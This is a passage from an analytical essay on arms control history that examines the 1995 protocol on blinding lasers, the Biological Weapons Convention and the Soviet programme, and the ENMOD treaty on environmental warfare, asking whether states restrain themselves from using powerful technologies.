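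Perry reversed that position on 1 September, the day after the LCMS contract. The Pentagon would now prohibit lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision". Human Rights Watch suspected that officials had chosen this wording to protect the LCMS, since it was supposedly aimed at people using optical instruments. But on 5 October the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the LCMS programme too. Eight days later the Vienna conference adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons.

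China had said little about a ban before the conference. Once there, it objected that a German draft was too weak because it wouldn't cover a soldier who blinded someone on his own initiative. Doswald-Beck reported signs that Norinco had withdrawn the ZM-87 from sale.

### What the protocol forbids

The ban covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision". The delegates disagreed about all three parts of that phrase.

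France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The Red Cross persuaded the delegates to state that the ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. The ban still depends on what the designers intended, so a laser that can blind is legal if its makers designed it only for other purposes.

The protocol defines "permanent blindness" as seriously disabling loss of sight with no prospect of recovery, and sets the threshold at vision worse than 20/200, measured using both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision has to be 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see at 200. A soldier who loses the sight of one eye but can see well with the other doesn't meet this threshold. An eye specialist told delegates that the scale was irrelevant to laser injuries, because it measures blurring and a laser destroys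 parts of the retina. Some delegations still insisted on a number, and one said its weapons designers needed it.

The term "unenhanced vision" covers people wearing glasses or contact lenses but not people looking through binoculars or gunsights. The protocol also exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) concluded that the text prohibits only attacks on the naked eye. Doswald-Beck replied that blinding someone through binoculars is deliberate and direct, and therefore not incidental. Her reading fits the protocol's purpose better, although the definition of the banned weapon supports Arkin's.

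| Action | Status under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Using a weapon designed to blind the naked eye permanently | Forbidden |
| Selling or giving such a weapon to anyone | Forbidden |
| Building or storing one | Allowed |
| Dazzling people temporarily | Allowed, with precautions against permanent blindness |
| Blinding someone by accident with a range-finder | Allowed, if the army took feasible precautions |
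| Blinding someone through binoculars | Disputed |

Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four objected that this would require verification, and there was no time to negotiate it.

The protocol's biggest gap is probably that it permits dazzling. A dazzler is a laser meant to overwhelm someone's sight temporarily, but Doswald-Beck notes that any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. Two specialists quoted by Human Rights Watch thought it almost impossible to dazzle anyone in daylight without causing lasting damage. When the protocol became law, Human Rights Watch (1998) warned that dazzlers might be "blinding laser weapons in disguise".

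### The record since 1995

The most serious allegations since the ban come from eastern Ukraine. Three Ukrainian border guards suffered eye burns near Maryinka in July 2016 while watching enemy territory through an optical device, and another was injured in March 2018. A border service general told the Kyiv Post that all four had almost fully recovered their sight. UNIAN's *Russian occupation forces in Donbas employ lasers to blind Ukrainian border guards* reported that a guard in a later case had lost 80% of the sight in his right eye. The Kyiv Post put the possible total at seven, including two soldiers whom the defence ministry mentioned. *Russia Reportedly Tests Prohibited Blinding Laser Weaponry in Donbas*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, treated the claims as not independently confirmed.

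Even if all these reports are true, it isn't clear that anyone broke the protocol. At least some of the guards were looking through optical devices, most recovered, and the worst reported injury was to one eye. To establish a breach, investigators would need to know what the laser was designed to do, and they would probably have to capture one to find out.

Most other incidents have involved lasers pointed at aircraft or ships in peacetime. Shearer (2018), in *How China's Laser Attacks on the U.S. Military*, reports that the Pentagon accused Chinese nationals in 2018 of aiming military-grade lasers at American pilots near Djibouti, and that two of the pilots suffered eye injuries. The Philippine coast guard said a Chinese vessel temporarily blinded some coast guard crew members with a laser in February 2023 (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023).

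Similar incidents continued in 2025. In July, Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea and summoned the Chinese ambassador (Euronews, 2025). The aircraft's crew abandoned the mission, and China denied the accusation. In November, the Russian ship Yantar directed lasers at British pilots who were monitoring it near Scotland. The Aviationist's *Russian Spy Ship Yantar Points Laser at RAF P-8 Poseidon* (2025) notes that the type of laser is unknown and that Russia and China routinely use lasers to drive surveillance aircraft away.

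None of these reports establishes that a laser permanently blinded anyone in 2025. The headline of Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's sci-fi laser weapon Tryzub blinds Russian pilots and melts drones mid-air* (2025) mentions blinded pilots, but the article opens by describing a weapon for use against drones and missiles. *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026) reports that American forces in Texas also used a laser against drones in August 2026, shooting down three that belonged to a Mexican cartel.

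Permanently blinding lasers therefore count as "built but not used" if the allegations are false, and as "used by a few violators" if some are true. Either way, they are evidence against the claim that people eventually abuse every powerful technology on a wide scale. Medical experts estimated in 1990 that lasers could damage the sight of 25% to 50% of unprotected soldiers in a battle, which would overwhelm any field hospital. That estimate supports calling them a powerful technology, though a critic could object that a laser rifle blinds only one soldier at a time.

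### Did armies want the weapon?

Doswald-Beck called the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle. That overlooks the Hague ban on gas shells and the allegations that lasers were used in Afghanistan and the Iran–Iraq War. It is safer to say that the ban came before blinding lasers were widely deployed. Scharre and Lamberth judge that the ban has "worked remarkably well", and campaigners can cite it as a precedent for other preemptive bans, including one on autonomous weapons.

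The precedent is weaker if the weapon was of little use. Crootof's point that armies could still dazzle their enemies is especially strong if dazzlers also blind at close range. After many interviews with people in the American programmes, Human Rights Watch concluded that laser weapons had very limited military value. Soldiers firing them couldn't easily tell whether they had hit anyone, and long-range guided weapons could already do much of what lasers did. As late as July 1995 the Army had no settled tactics for using them. Even $400 million over two decades is only about $20 million a year, a small sum for the Pentagon. Jan Lodal, a senior defence official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

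Both sources had reasons to play down the weapon's value. Human Rights Watch was arguing that blinding caused unnecessary suffering, a legal argument that is easier to win if the weapon is of little use. The Pentagon was explaining why it had changed its mind under pressure.

There is also some evidence that the military wanted these weapons. The Marine Corps ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat, and the Army wanted thousands of LCMS units. In The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*, a Pentagon spokesman said the weapon was cancelled because it had little real value and was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. But the LCMS had already failed early field tests because of its weight when the government approved the production contract, so its weight can't explain why the Pentagon cancelled it five weeks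 later. Political pressure explains the timing much better, though it might not have stopped a weapon that generals considered essential.

Moral revulsion was part of that pressure. The Red Cross had put soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover of its campaign brochure. Perry found little support among senior officers for blinding as a useful or appropriate method of warfare. In Somalia in January 1995, before any ban, the American commander, Anthony Zinni, forbade his troops to dazzle people with the experimental lasers they had been sent. But several governments that accepted a ban on blinding with lasers refused to ban weapons that blind by other means, which suggests that the injury itself was not what repelled them.

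Armies also feared for their own soldiers. Small laser weapons would probably have spread quickly, and the Marine Corps worried that enemies with adjustable lasers could defeat protective goggles. The United States relied heavily on pilots and magnifying sights, so it had a lot to lose if everyone had such weapons. This gave it a selfish reason to support a ban even if the LCMS was useful.

Military records from before September 1995 could show which of these motives mattered most. Field trials comparing the LCMS with dazzlers and ordinary rifles would show how much of an advantage the Army was giving up, and a large one would count against the usefulness view. Records explaining why troops never used Stingray and Dazer in the Gulf would also help, since commanders may have had legal doubts or no need for the lasers. For China, the best evidence would be Norinco's order book, because withdrawing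 a product that nobody was buying would have cost the company almost nothing.

Human Rights Watch expected lighter and more powerful lasers to remove the practical obstacles to blinding weapons. Lasers did improve, and Laser Wars' *This Is What Laser Warfare Looks Like* reports that Russia has deployed a Chinese-made 30-kilowatt laser since at least May 2025. Yet no government has openly adopted a weapon for permanently blinding soldiers. This suggests that the norm itself has some effect, though the evidence would be stronger if armies could not use dazzlers instead.

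## Biological weapons

The law on biological weapons is broader than the protocol on blinding lasers, which lets armies build and store the weapons but not use them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids using biological weapons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids developing, making or keeping them. Biological weapons are the hardest case in the record to classify because states have mostly obeyed the Geneva Protocol since 1945, but the Soviet Union broke the Convention on an enormous scale.

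Enemark (2011), in *Farewell to WMD*, describes biological weapons as microorganisms spread deliberately to cause disease and death. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also covers toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Estimates of the harm these weapons could do vary greatly. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment concluded that, under the right conditions, biological weapons could kill more people, pound for pound, than nuclear weapons. But the office called its own assumptions "somewhat arbitrary", and Enemark complains that people who cite the estimate usually leave that out. He thinks mass deaths are possible but the least likely result of an attack. That possibility is enough to make biological weapons a powerful technology.

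### Japan's attacks in China

Japan is the only state known to have waged biological warfare on a large scale in modern times. Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, ran a network of laboratories in occupied China from the 1930s. Staff at Unit 731, the best known laboratory, infected prisoners and killed an estimated 3,000 people in experiments. Between 1940 and 1942, Japanese forces spread disease in Chinese cities, including Ningbo and Changde, and in parts of the countryside.

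Nobody knows how many people died. The outbreak in Ningbo killed about a hundred, and the highest estimates for all the attacks are in the hundreds of thousands. War had already uprooted and weakened much of the population, so historians can't easily tell deliberate outbreaks from natural ones. In 2002 a Tokyo court accepted that the attacks had taken place and killed many people, but it refused to award compensation.

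Japan had signed the Geneva Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so the treaty did not strictly bind it. The attacks were still abuse, because they were deliberate, did serious harm and broke a rule that dozens of states had accepted.

Biological weapons have also hurt the attackers. In 1942, Japanese troops advanced into parts of Zhejiang province that their own side had contaminated, and a captured soldier told American interrogators that more than 1,700 of them had died. The figure depends on his word alone, but the incident is the best-known wartime example of a biological weapon infecting the army that used it.

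The victors were revolted by all this but still wanted the results. American officials protected Ishii and his colleagues from prosecution in exchange for their data. The Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese servicemen in 1949, but Western governments largely dismissed the trial as propaganda.

### Why the United States gave up its arsenal

By 1969 the United States had a working biological arsenal and a research programme dating from the Second World War. President Nixon gave up the weapons on 25 November that year. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, said the effects of germ warfare would be huge, hard to predict and perhaps impossible to control, and that it could start global epidemics.

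In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger turned the announcement into orders. The government would confine its biological research to defence, and a committee of senior officials would review that research every year. The memorandum still allowed scientists to study offensive methods where they needed to know what they were defending against. Nixon also decided to support a British draft of a treaty and to ask the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had signed in 1925.

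Nixon decided to renounce biological weapons after months of review inside the government, and the National Security Archive (2001) has published declassified papers on the decision. Officials doubted that a commander could rely on a weapon that takes days to work and depends on the weather. The United States could already use its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised officials, also argued that it was not in a rich country's interest to pioneer a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president saying that America would never use germs, and that if anyone used them on America, it would reply with nuclear weapons.

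Nixon also had political reasons to renounce biological weapons. The war in Vietnam had made the government unpopular, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army testing ground in Utah after a chemical weapons trial. A dramatic gesture for peace was useful to him, and he gave up little by making this one.

All of this fits the usefulness view well. On the same day, Nixon kept the American stock of lethal chemical weapons, promising only not to use them first, and he exempted the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep biological weapons as an option, and after large trials in the Pacific in the 1960s, some of the programme's scientists were convinced that the weapons would work over very wide areas.

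Nixon's decision counts against von Neumann's argument that competition makes it unsafe for any government to give up a weapon its rivals might keep. Nixon gave up biological weapons unilaterally, before any treaty existed and without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. By 1973 the Army had destroyed its stockpile.

### A treaty without inspectors

In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical ones, because an agreement on them looked easier to reach. The resulting convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapon. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, counts 190 states parties, including Comoros and Kiribati, which joined in 2025.

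Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological agents and toxins of kinds and in amounts that have no peaceful or protective justification, along with equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. A ban on dangerous germs themselves would have been unworkable because vaccine makers and hospitals need to handle them. But under this wording, the same flask can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends to do with it. Article II requires states to destroy any weapons they have or divert them to peaceful uses.

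No inspectors check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other four permanent members, had a veto. The negotiators accepted this weakness partly because they thought the weapons had little military value. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an arms control agreement can work with poor monitoring if a cheater has little to gain. Applying that reasoning here was a problem because Washington had judged the potential gain for both sides, and Moscow judged it quite differently.

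In 1987 the parties began exchanging annual declarations about their laboratories and outbreaks of disease. The declarations are only a political commitment, and nobody verifies them. More than 110 states submitted one in 2024, a record, but over a third of the members did not.

### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union had done military research on disease since the 1920s. Around the time it signed the convention, it began expanding that work into the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it took place inside Biopreparat, an organization founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. By some estimates, the programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, spread over dozens of sites.

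Two motives seem to have mattered most. Prominent Soviet biologists told the leadership that the new science of genetic engineering would transform biological weapons and that the country was falling behind. Many officials also assumed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick and that the Americans had moved their programme somewhere secret. If so, the treaty did little to reassure Soviet officials, because it gave them no way to find out that they were wrong.

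In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat from the black market. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, and the US government raised the matter publicly the next year. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, and for more than a decade outsiders could not determine the cause. When Soviet doctors presented the meat theory in the United States in 1988, Meselson was among the scientists who found it plausible.

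After the Soviet Union collapsed, Matthew Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and autopsy notes hidden from the KGB. These showed that the victims had breathed in anthrax rather than eaten it. The team then used interviews, gravestones and official lists of the dead to work out where each victim had been in early April 1979. Some had been in the area only briefly, on a military training course, which helped date the release to Monday 2 April.

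The researchers mapped where the victims had been during the day that Monday. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military compound to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died along the same line in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind blew along that line that day. Bad meat sold around the city would not have made people ill in a straight line downwind of a laboratory. Meselson and his colleagues published the results in *Science* in 1994 and counted at least 66 deaths.

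By then the Russian government had admitted to the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. On 11 April 1992, according to the US State Department (2025), President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that it had existed. The following month Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak there, told a newspaper that the military had caused it.

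By then, the treaty had been in force for 17 years. The violation came to light through an accident, a defector and a change of regime, none of which the treaty had provided for.

### Attacks by cults and individuals

Small groups have attempted biological attacks too, with much less effect than people often fear. These are the three best-known cases:

| Attackers | What they did | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
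| Rajneesh cult, Oregon, 1984 | Contaminated food in restaurants, hoping to keep voters away from a local election | 751 ill, no deaths |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1990–95 | Tried repeatedly to spread disease and toxins around Tokyo | None known |
| Sender of anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Posted letters to news organizations and two senators | 5 dead, 17 others ill |

The Oregon attack went unrecognized for about a year. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and they learned that the outbreak was deliberate only after the cult's leaders fell out and began accusing each other. An attack that causes an ordinary illness can be mistaken for a natural outbreak, so others may have gone unnoticed.

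Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than most terrorist groups and included trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed so completely that the public didn't know about them until later. The cult's attacks on the public killed people only after it turned to a chemical weapon.

The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was probably not an amateur. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory, had acted alone, which would mean that the deadliest of these attacks came from inside a programme meant to protect people from them. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and in 2011 a National Academy of Sciences review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

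These attacks killed five people between them. The accident at Sverdlovsk killed more than ten times as many.

### Accusations and talks up to 2026

During the 1990s diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of defence laboratories and drug companies. The US refusal was decisive, although Wan and colleagues write that the major powers blocked the protocol.

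This is the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it is especially difficult for biological weapons. Legal vaccine work looks much like illegal weapons work, so inspectors would have needed to look very closely. The American government was also keeping some defensive projects secret. The *New York Times* revealed them in September 2001, and some arms control lawyers thought they came close to breaking the treaty.

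The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, so governments have had to rely on their intelligence agencies. The US State Department's 2025 report concludes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and that Russia and North Korea are both violating the convention. It also raises concerns about China and Iran. The public evidence against Russia includes expensive renovations at a military institute near Moscow and years of declarations with "nothing new to declare". This is suspicious, but the renovated buildings could serve defence as well as attack, and any stronger evidence the department has is secret.

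American lists of suspected violators have changed over time. According to the Arms Control Association, a US report covering 2002 and 2003 named six countries as having or seeking biological weapons, including Cuba and Syria, which are not among the countries assessed in 2025. In 2003, the United States also invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. An American accusation is a reason to investigate a country, but it isn't enough to count it as a violator.

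In 2022 Russia made an accusation of its own, using the convention's complaint procedure for the first time to claim that the United States was running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for a Security Council investigation. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that Russia repeated the claim in June 2026, citing newly declassified material that included a map of Ukrainian laboratories working on dangerous diseases. But the convention allows such work for peaceful purposes, so the map alone is not evidence of a violation.

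Secrecy creates suspicion even where there may be nothing to find. The Straits Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026) describes the death of a 28-year-old researcher from an unidentified infection at a plague institute in Irkutsk. Officials ruled out one form of plague but did not name the cause. The article does not link her death to weapons, but outsiders have few ways to check how safely such closed laboratories work.

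In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. It operates by consensus, so any one country can block it. The group's December 2025 session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on about 93.5% of the text. That figure overstates how close the talks are to success, because none of the text is binding until every country accepts all of it.

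Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned whether any verification measures should be legally binding, much the same issue that ended the talks in 2001. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better, and CBW Events suggested the Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice.

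The group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a message reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), António Guterres credited the convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe for over 50 years but noted that it still has no way to verify compliance. All the parties will consider the group's results at a conference in 2027.

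### Abuse or restraint?

How biological weapons are classified depends on whether we count building them or only using them. On the scale of outcomes, they reached "used by a few violators" in 1940–42, when Japan was the main violator. No state is known to have used them to a comparable extent since, though there are allegations of smaller uses, for example by Rhodesian forces in the 1970s.

The record looks far worse for possession than for use. Britain, France, Canada, Iraq and South Africa also had programmes at some point, and the largest programme, the Soviet one, grew under a treaty that prohibited it. Strictly, the Soviet programme was a breach of the treaty rather than an abuse, because the Soviet Union is not known to have used the weapons in war and the deaths at Sverdlovsk were accidental. But a definition of abuse that counts only deliberate use leaves out most of what people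 feared about a secret arsenal of that size.

Biological weapons were never widely used, so the case counts against the universal version of the claim, though it supports the minimal one. It also supports the inevitability view's first prediction, that somebody will build whatever is possible, but gives less support to the second, that the weapons will spread. CBW Events argues that the convention deserves much of the credit for the weapons not becoming as widespread as commentators had feared. That is hard to prove, because several other things also discouraged states during the same period.

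### Why use has stayed rare

Doubtful military value is the simplest explanation, and it accounts well for Nixon's decision but not for the Soviet programme. Enemark notes that living agents may die before they reach anyone, the weather can ruin an attack, victims take time to fall ill, and doctors can treat many of them. The Soviet Union knew all this and still spent two decades on its programme, so its leaders clearly thought the weapons were worth having, perhaps as an addition to their nuclear forces in an all-out war. This makes the lack of known use since 1945 better evidence of restraint than the clean record of blinding lasers, which no state pursued on anything like that scale.

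Events in Zhejiang showed that biological weapons could infect the side using them, and Nixon publicly gave this danger as a reason for renouncing them. The danger is a strong objection to using contagious diseases, but a weaker one to using diseases like anthrax that don't pass from person to person, especially against a target on another continent. The Soviet programme worked on both kinds.

Fear of retaliation probably mattered as well. Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents by the 1991 Gulf War but didn't use them. American officials had warned it of severe consequences if it used such weapons. Like most evidence for deterrence, this is only suggestive, since nobody can be sure what Saddam Hussein would have done without the warning.

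The stigma against using disease as a weapon has changed what states say more reliably than what they build. The Soviet government hid its biological weapons and never claimed a right to them. Russia still praises the treaty banning them, which Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, called one of the pillars of international security. Such praise may require nothing of Russia, but secrecy did make the Soviet weapons harder to develop.

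Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and also studied the programmes of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that the hardest thing for a bioweapons programme to acquire is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. A cook who follows a chef's recipe may still produce a poor dish, and living organisms are far less predictable than ingredients. A team also needs people with different specialities who trust each other and stay together long enough to solve problems.

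Secrecy makes biological weapons harder to develop. Soviet managers kept institutes from knowing about each other's work, and instructions that had worked at one site often failed at another until experienced staff came to help. Aum's leaders chose people for loyalty and kept much of the work within a small circle. So although the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, it may have slowed violators by forcing them to work in secret. If so, the norm against these weapons caused part of the practical difficulty of making them, and the two explanations are compatible.

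Ouagrham-Gormley's argument explains the failures of small groups better than it explains the restraint of large states. With enough money and time, the Soviet Union overcame most of its problems, and the United States had a working arsenal when it gave up its programme. It is also unclear how long the need for hands-on skill will remain a barrier. Some biologists think that automated equipment, commercial laboratory services and AI assistance are making it possible to buy skills that once took years to learn. She is sceptical, because earlier techniques that were supposed to make biology easy still required hands-on experience.

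## Changing the environment as a weapon

Between 1967 and 1972 the US Air Force tried to gain an advantage in the Vietnam War by making it rain. In 1977 the United States signed a treaty against changing the environment for hostile purposes. It is unclear whether this counts as a state renouncing a technology it had used, because the treaty deals mainly with techniques that nobody had, and lawyers could argue about whether it forbids what the Air Force did.

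### Rain over the Ho Chi Minh trail

North Vietnam moved troops and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh trail, a network of mostly unpaved roads through Laos. By 1966 bombing had failed to stop the traffic, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Popeye the Weatherman*, and Pentagon scientists hoped extra rain would do better. Trucks could barely use the roads once the monsoon had soaked them, so the plan was to make the wet season longer.

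The fullest account comes from a secret briefing that Pentagon officials gave two senators in March 1974, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed in *Weather Modification* (1974). Aircraft dropped cartridges of silver iodide or lead iodide into rising air inside clouds. The particles made very cold water droplets freeze, which released heat. The warmed air rose faster and drew in moist air from below, so the cloud grew until it collapsed in a shower. The effect normally lasted about half an hour, and the method worked only where suitable clouds had already formed.

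In an October 1966 trial, more than 85% of the clouds reacted as the scientists had hoped. Crews then flew 2,602 missions between March 1967 and July 1972 and used 47,409 cartridges, mostly over Laos. The programme cost about $3.6 million a year, which was very little by the standards of that war.

Nobody could establish how well the cloud seeding worked. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it had increased rainfall by up to 30% in limited areas, but there were too few weather stations to check this. Sensors in eastern Laos detected over 9,000 enemy movements a week in early April 1971 and fewer than 900 by the end of June. But the monsoon ruins the roads in those months anyway, and one of the sharpest drops in June came during a typhoon. The briefing officer called the results "limited and unverifiable". Dennis Doolin, a senior Pentagon official, doubted that anyone on the ground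 could tell 21 inches of rain from 23.

The CIA tried something similar. Its *Weather Modification in Southeast Asia* describes a limited experiment with "mud-making", in which one road "simply slid into a valley".

The rainmaking is hard to call an abuse without better evidence that it caused serious harm. Doolin thought it was humane, if it worked, because he would rather be stopped by a rainstorm than by bombs. Senator Pell, who led the hearings, worried less about rainmaking than about techniques that might follow, such as steering hurricanes or causing earthquakes.

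### How the programme ended

Doolin was responsible for Southeast Asia in the Defense Secretary's office, yet he learned of the programme from a newspaper. Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War* traces the first disclosure to a column by Jack Anderson in March 1971. In April 1972, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told the Senate that the United States had never seeded clouds over North Vietnam. In January 1974 he wrote to correct himself, saying he had only just learned of flights there in 1967 and 1968.

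On 3 July 1972, the *New York Times* published a detailed report by Seymour Hersh on the programme, and the Air Force flew its last mission two days later. According to The VVA Veteran, a magazine for Vietnam veterans, the State Department had approved the programme on the understanding that it would stop if it became legally or politically controversial. Publicity therefore probably helped end it, though the American war was also winding down. The flights stopped almost five years before any state could sign the treaty on environmental warfare, although Verfassungsblog's essay credits treaties with ending the weather programmes of this period.

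Also in July 1972, the US government renounced hostile use of climate modification, even if it later proved feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Environmental Modification Convention*. "Climate" here meant long-term conditions, which the government couldn't modify, rather than the weather on a given day. The Carnegie Council's *Environmental War* notes that the government took no explicit stand against rainmaking. It therefore kept the option of resuming rainmaking, which it had just stopped.

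Pell wanted a much broader ban. In July 1973 the Senate voted 82 to 10 for his resolution urging a treaty against any use of environmental modification as a weapon. His draft treaty covered rain and fog and would also have banned research aimed at such weapons.

### A threshold that spared rainmaking

U.S. agencies disagreed about how much to restrict environmental warfare. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to ban all hostile uses, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no limits. The Defense Secretary's office proposed a compromise that would ban only techniques with "long-lasting, widespread, or severe effects", which would leave armies free to make rain or fog on a small scale.

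In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger warned President Ford in 1974 that critics would notice the United States was proposing to ban everything "except the things we know how to do and have done". He still recommended the compromise as an opening position, partly because other countries might never detect small-scale rainmaking, while large-scale changes would be easier to verify.

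The Soviet Union took the subject to the United Nations that year, and in August 1975 the superpowers submitted identical drafts. The General Assembly adopted the Environmental Modification Convention, usually called ENMOD, in December 1976, and it opened for signature the following May. It forbids the hostile use of environmental modification if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe" and cause damage or injury to another state in the treaty. The negotiators recorded what they meant by those words in a separate set of understandings, which the ICRC (2026) summarizes:

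- **Widespread:** covering several hundred square kilometres.
- **Long-lasting:** continuing for months, or about a season.
- **Severe:** seriously or significantly disrupting or harming human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

Any one of the three conditions is enough under ENMOD, which sets a much lower threshold than a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. That addition uses similar words but joins them with "and", so an attack must meet all three conditions, and its drafters took "long-term" to mean a decade or more.

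The threshold may even be low enough to cover the rainmaking it was supposed to exclude. The officer who briefed Pell said that crews working in ideal conditions could merge clouds into a storm about 20 miles across, an area of roughly 800 square kilometres, and the campaign as a whole aimed to extend the rainy season. *Paper Prepared by Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* had distinguished localized rainmaking, which the Pentagon's wording would permit, from "continuous and extended" rainmaking, which it would not. Six years of seeding over the same roads looks more like the second, although Guhin and Kissinger both assumed that the wording did not cover the campaign.

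The ENMOD treaty doesn't restrict research and expressly exempts peaceful uses. A state can seed clouds to relieve a drought or clear fog from an airport with the same aircraft and chemicals that it would use to make rain over an enemy's roads. Only the purpose differs, so inspectors would learn little from looking at the equipment.

### Burning wells and broken dams

ENMOD covers techniques that change the Earth, its living things or outer space through "the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". Many lawyers think this means only advanced methods, such as setting off an earthquake. The legal scholar Jarose argues in *A Sleeping Giant* (2024) that the definition also includes simple methods, such as fire and explosives, if the attacker intends to change the environment. During the negotiations, several delegations mentioned burning forests and diverting rivers. In 1992 the parties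 accepted that spraying herbicides could break the treaty if it upset the ecological balance of a region.

In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. One legal scholar whom Jarose cites concluded that ENMOD did not apply, because Iraq was not trying to change the climate, but Peace Magazine's *How Much is Too Much?* suggested that the treaty could forbid attacks on oil wells in the Gulf. Iraq had signed ENMOD but never ratified it, so the treaty did not bind Iraq under either reading.

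The Kakhovka dam in Ukraine is a stronger case, since both Russia and Ukraine are parties to ENMOD. The dam broke in June 2023, and Jarose puts the affected area at 7,300 square kilometres, far above the threshold. She thinks its destruction was probably a violation if Russia did it intentionally, which Russia denies. It might be a violation even under some narrower readings of the treaty, because the water itself did the damage. But ENMOD does not cover environmental damage that is only a side effect of an attack. If soldiers blew up the dam to cut the road across it, and the flood was incidental, they may not have broken the treaty.

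Ukraine could complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. States have rarely alleged violations of ENMOD, but this is weak evidence of compliance because they disagree so much about what the treaty forbids.

### Was anyone tempted?

American officials did not think they were giving up much. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting* record a White House discussion in August 1974 in which a Defense Department official said "we don't have the capability or technology" for most of the techniques to be banned. Kissinger asked whether it was possible to start an earthquake in Nevada and send it to Siberia, and was told it was not. He added that in a major war the United States would have to reassess its position anyway.

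The Pentagon's study, *Paper Prepared in the Department of Defense* (Office of the Historian), called the state of the art "minimal" even for modifying fog and rain. Guhin described weather modification as a "weapon of opportunity" because a commander would need suitable clouds at the same time and place as a military reason to use them. Changing the climate was an even worse option because it might harm the attacker's own climate. The Joint Chiefs said that the limited ban would not seriously damage the country's military position.

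This fits the usefulness view almost perfectly. Environmental warfare is also a poor counterexample to the claim that people abuse every powerful technology, because the rainmaking that the Air Force used was not very powerful and nobody knew how to build the powerful versions. The Joint Chiefs wanted to avoid any limits, which shows some interest in keeping the option open, but Kissinger thought the military case even for rainmaking was not "very strong".

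In 1955, von Neumann predicted that people would intervene in the climate within a few decades and exploit the results. He was partly right. Military rainmaking began only about twelve years later. He also expected constructive work to supply the knowledge for hostile uses, and it did, since Guhin noted that the science behind environmental warfare came largely from civilian programmes. But no state is known to have attacked another by changing its climate in the 71 years since the forecast. Von Neumann's main mistake was probably to expect reliable climate control so soon, and that is weak evidence about whether governments would have resisted using it.

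### Solar geoengineering as a later test

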